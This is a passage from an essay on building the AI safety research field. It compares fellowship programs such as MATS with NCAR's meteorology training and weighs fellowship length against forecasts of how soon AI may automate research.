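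Long terms and seminars would work no matter who runs the program. A company would find it harder to let fellows choose their own research questions and return to universities, because it has an interest in what they study and in hiring them afterward. More than a third of Anthropic's former fellows have joined the company.

NCAR's planners addressed a similar access problem by sharing aircraft, radar and a computer with universities. The equivalent in AI safety would be a public laboratory where outsiders could study advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute, which has hosted MATS fellows, partly fills that role. But public ownership would not guarantee independence, as events at NCAR in December 2025 showed.

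### The reverse of meteorology's shortage

In 1958 meteorology departments had room for at least 50 percent more students but couldn't find them. AI safety seems to have the opposite problem. In summer 2026 MATS had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers. The field's growth helps explain why. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, the number of people working full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025.

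Steady growth at that rate doubles the field about every 20 months, so about half of the people in it in 2025 had joined within the previous 20 months, or more than half if many others had left. AI safety has many newcomers and few people experienced enough to train them, whereas American meteorology in 1958 had plenty of people in their late thirties and hardly any under 30.

Some people who fund and run programs still describe talent as scarce. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker believes that many of the people large safety organizations are about to hire would do more good by founding or helping to lead training programs. *What were mistakes of AI safety field building* mentions the criticism that the field has designed its recruitment too much around researchers. Both views imply that the field is shorter of organizers and managers than of applicants for research posts.

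NCAR designed its fellowship to attract scientists to a subject they had not considered, which AI safety needs less. The longer fellowship term and the visits for established professors are more relevant, since both could produce supervisors. Recruiting senior people from neighboring fields could also produce them, and MATS and Anthropic have begun to do this with their residencies.

### Is there enough time?

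Meteorology's planners could assume that people who entered the field in 1964 would have 30 or 40 years to use their training, but AI safety programs can't assume the same because AI may soon do much of the research.

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

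Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's published findings that researchers may have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Better models come partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, progress on methods grows with the square root of labor, so labor must increase four- to ninefold.

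Cotra raises this to about tenfold because new improvements get harder to find, and stresses that the number is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

If this is even roughly right, a fellow who can use only public models will do far less in three months than someone inside the company. Practice at choosing problems may also stay useful longer than practice at running experiments, because much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and deciding which safety question matters isn't one of them. But this is a guess about technology that is changing quickly.

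Forecasters disagree about how much time is left before AI surpasses human experts. Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, because the evidence that AI could keep improving itself on a fixed amount of computing and data seems insufficient to him. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50 percent and expects superintelligence in 2027.

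A simple calculation shows how much this matters for the length of a fellowship. Suppose someone starts in October 2027 and works in AI safety until human researchers are no longer useful:

| Human researchers stop being useful | Years of work after 12 weeks' training | Years of work after two years' training | Productivity the longer training must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 1 | 0 | no amount is enough |
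| January 2031 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.4 times |
| January 2035 | 7 | 5.25 | 1.3 times |
| January 2040 | 12 | 10.25 | 1.2 times |

The last column compares the two fellows' productivity after training. If research lasts until Erdil's median date, the longer program has to make someone only about 20 percent more productive than the shorter one would, which seems easy when that person starts with a bachelor's degree. If research lasts until 2031, the longer program has to make them more than twice as productive. AI could also take over safety research years before it automates all other work, in which case 2040 is too late even for someone who shares Erdil's view.

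The calculation is unfair to long fellowships because it leaves out the research fellows do during them. It also exaggerates the difference from MATS. A MATS fellow who started in October 2027 and got a 12-month extension would finish around the beginning of 2029, only nine months before someone on a two-year term.

On Kokotajlo's forecast, even a 12-week program looks like a poor choice. To argue for training, the grantmaker first imagines that you persuade an equally talented friend to do this work for the rest of their life, which roughly doubles your impact. If the work lasts only another year, the friend adds only one year of work. People who expect superintelligence in 2027 should probably prefer recruiting experienced researchers who need little training, which Anthropic's six-week residencies could do.

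Bioethics is an encouraging example of a field that formed quickly enough to influence policy. According to Muehlhauser, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, founded in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Tom Beauchamp, who joined it in 1973 or 1974, was the main author of the Belmont Report of 1978, one of the field's most influential documents. When government commissions and courts took up medical ethics, they relied heavily on people who had already spent years on it. Governments may turn to AI safety researchers just as suddenly. But Muehlhauser thought that the funders of bioethics had also been lucky, and the Belmont Report came seven years after the institute's founding. Seven years from now is the end of 2033.

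Writers who compare AI safety with climate change tend to advise patience. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommends a long-term effort to build organizations that can develop strategies and form relationships with people in power. *Notes from the other existential risk* warns about targets such as 1.5°C of warming, which many people came to regard as a cliff edge although scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures. Both comparisons concern climate policy more than the training of scientists, but the warning about targets also applies to forecasts of superintelligence. A program that treated 2029 as the end of useful human research would be badly prepared if Erdil is right.

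A program with a short first stage and a long extension could put off deciding how long to train people. It could admit them for 12 weeks in October 2027, then decide each year, based on the evidence at that point, whether another year of training still made sense.
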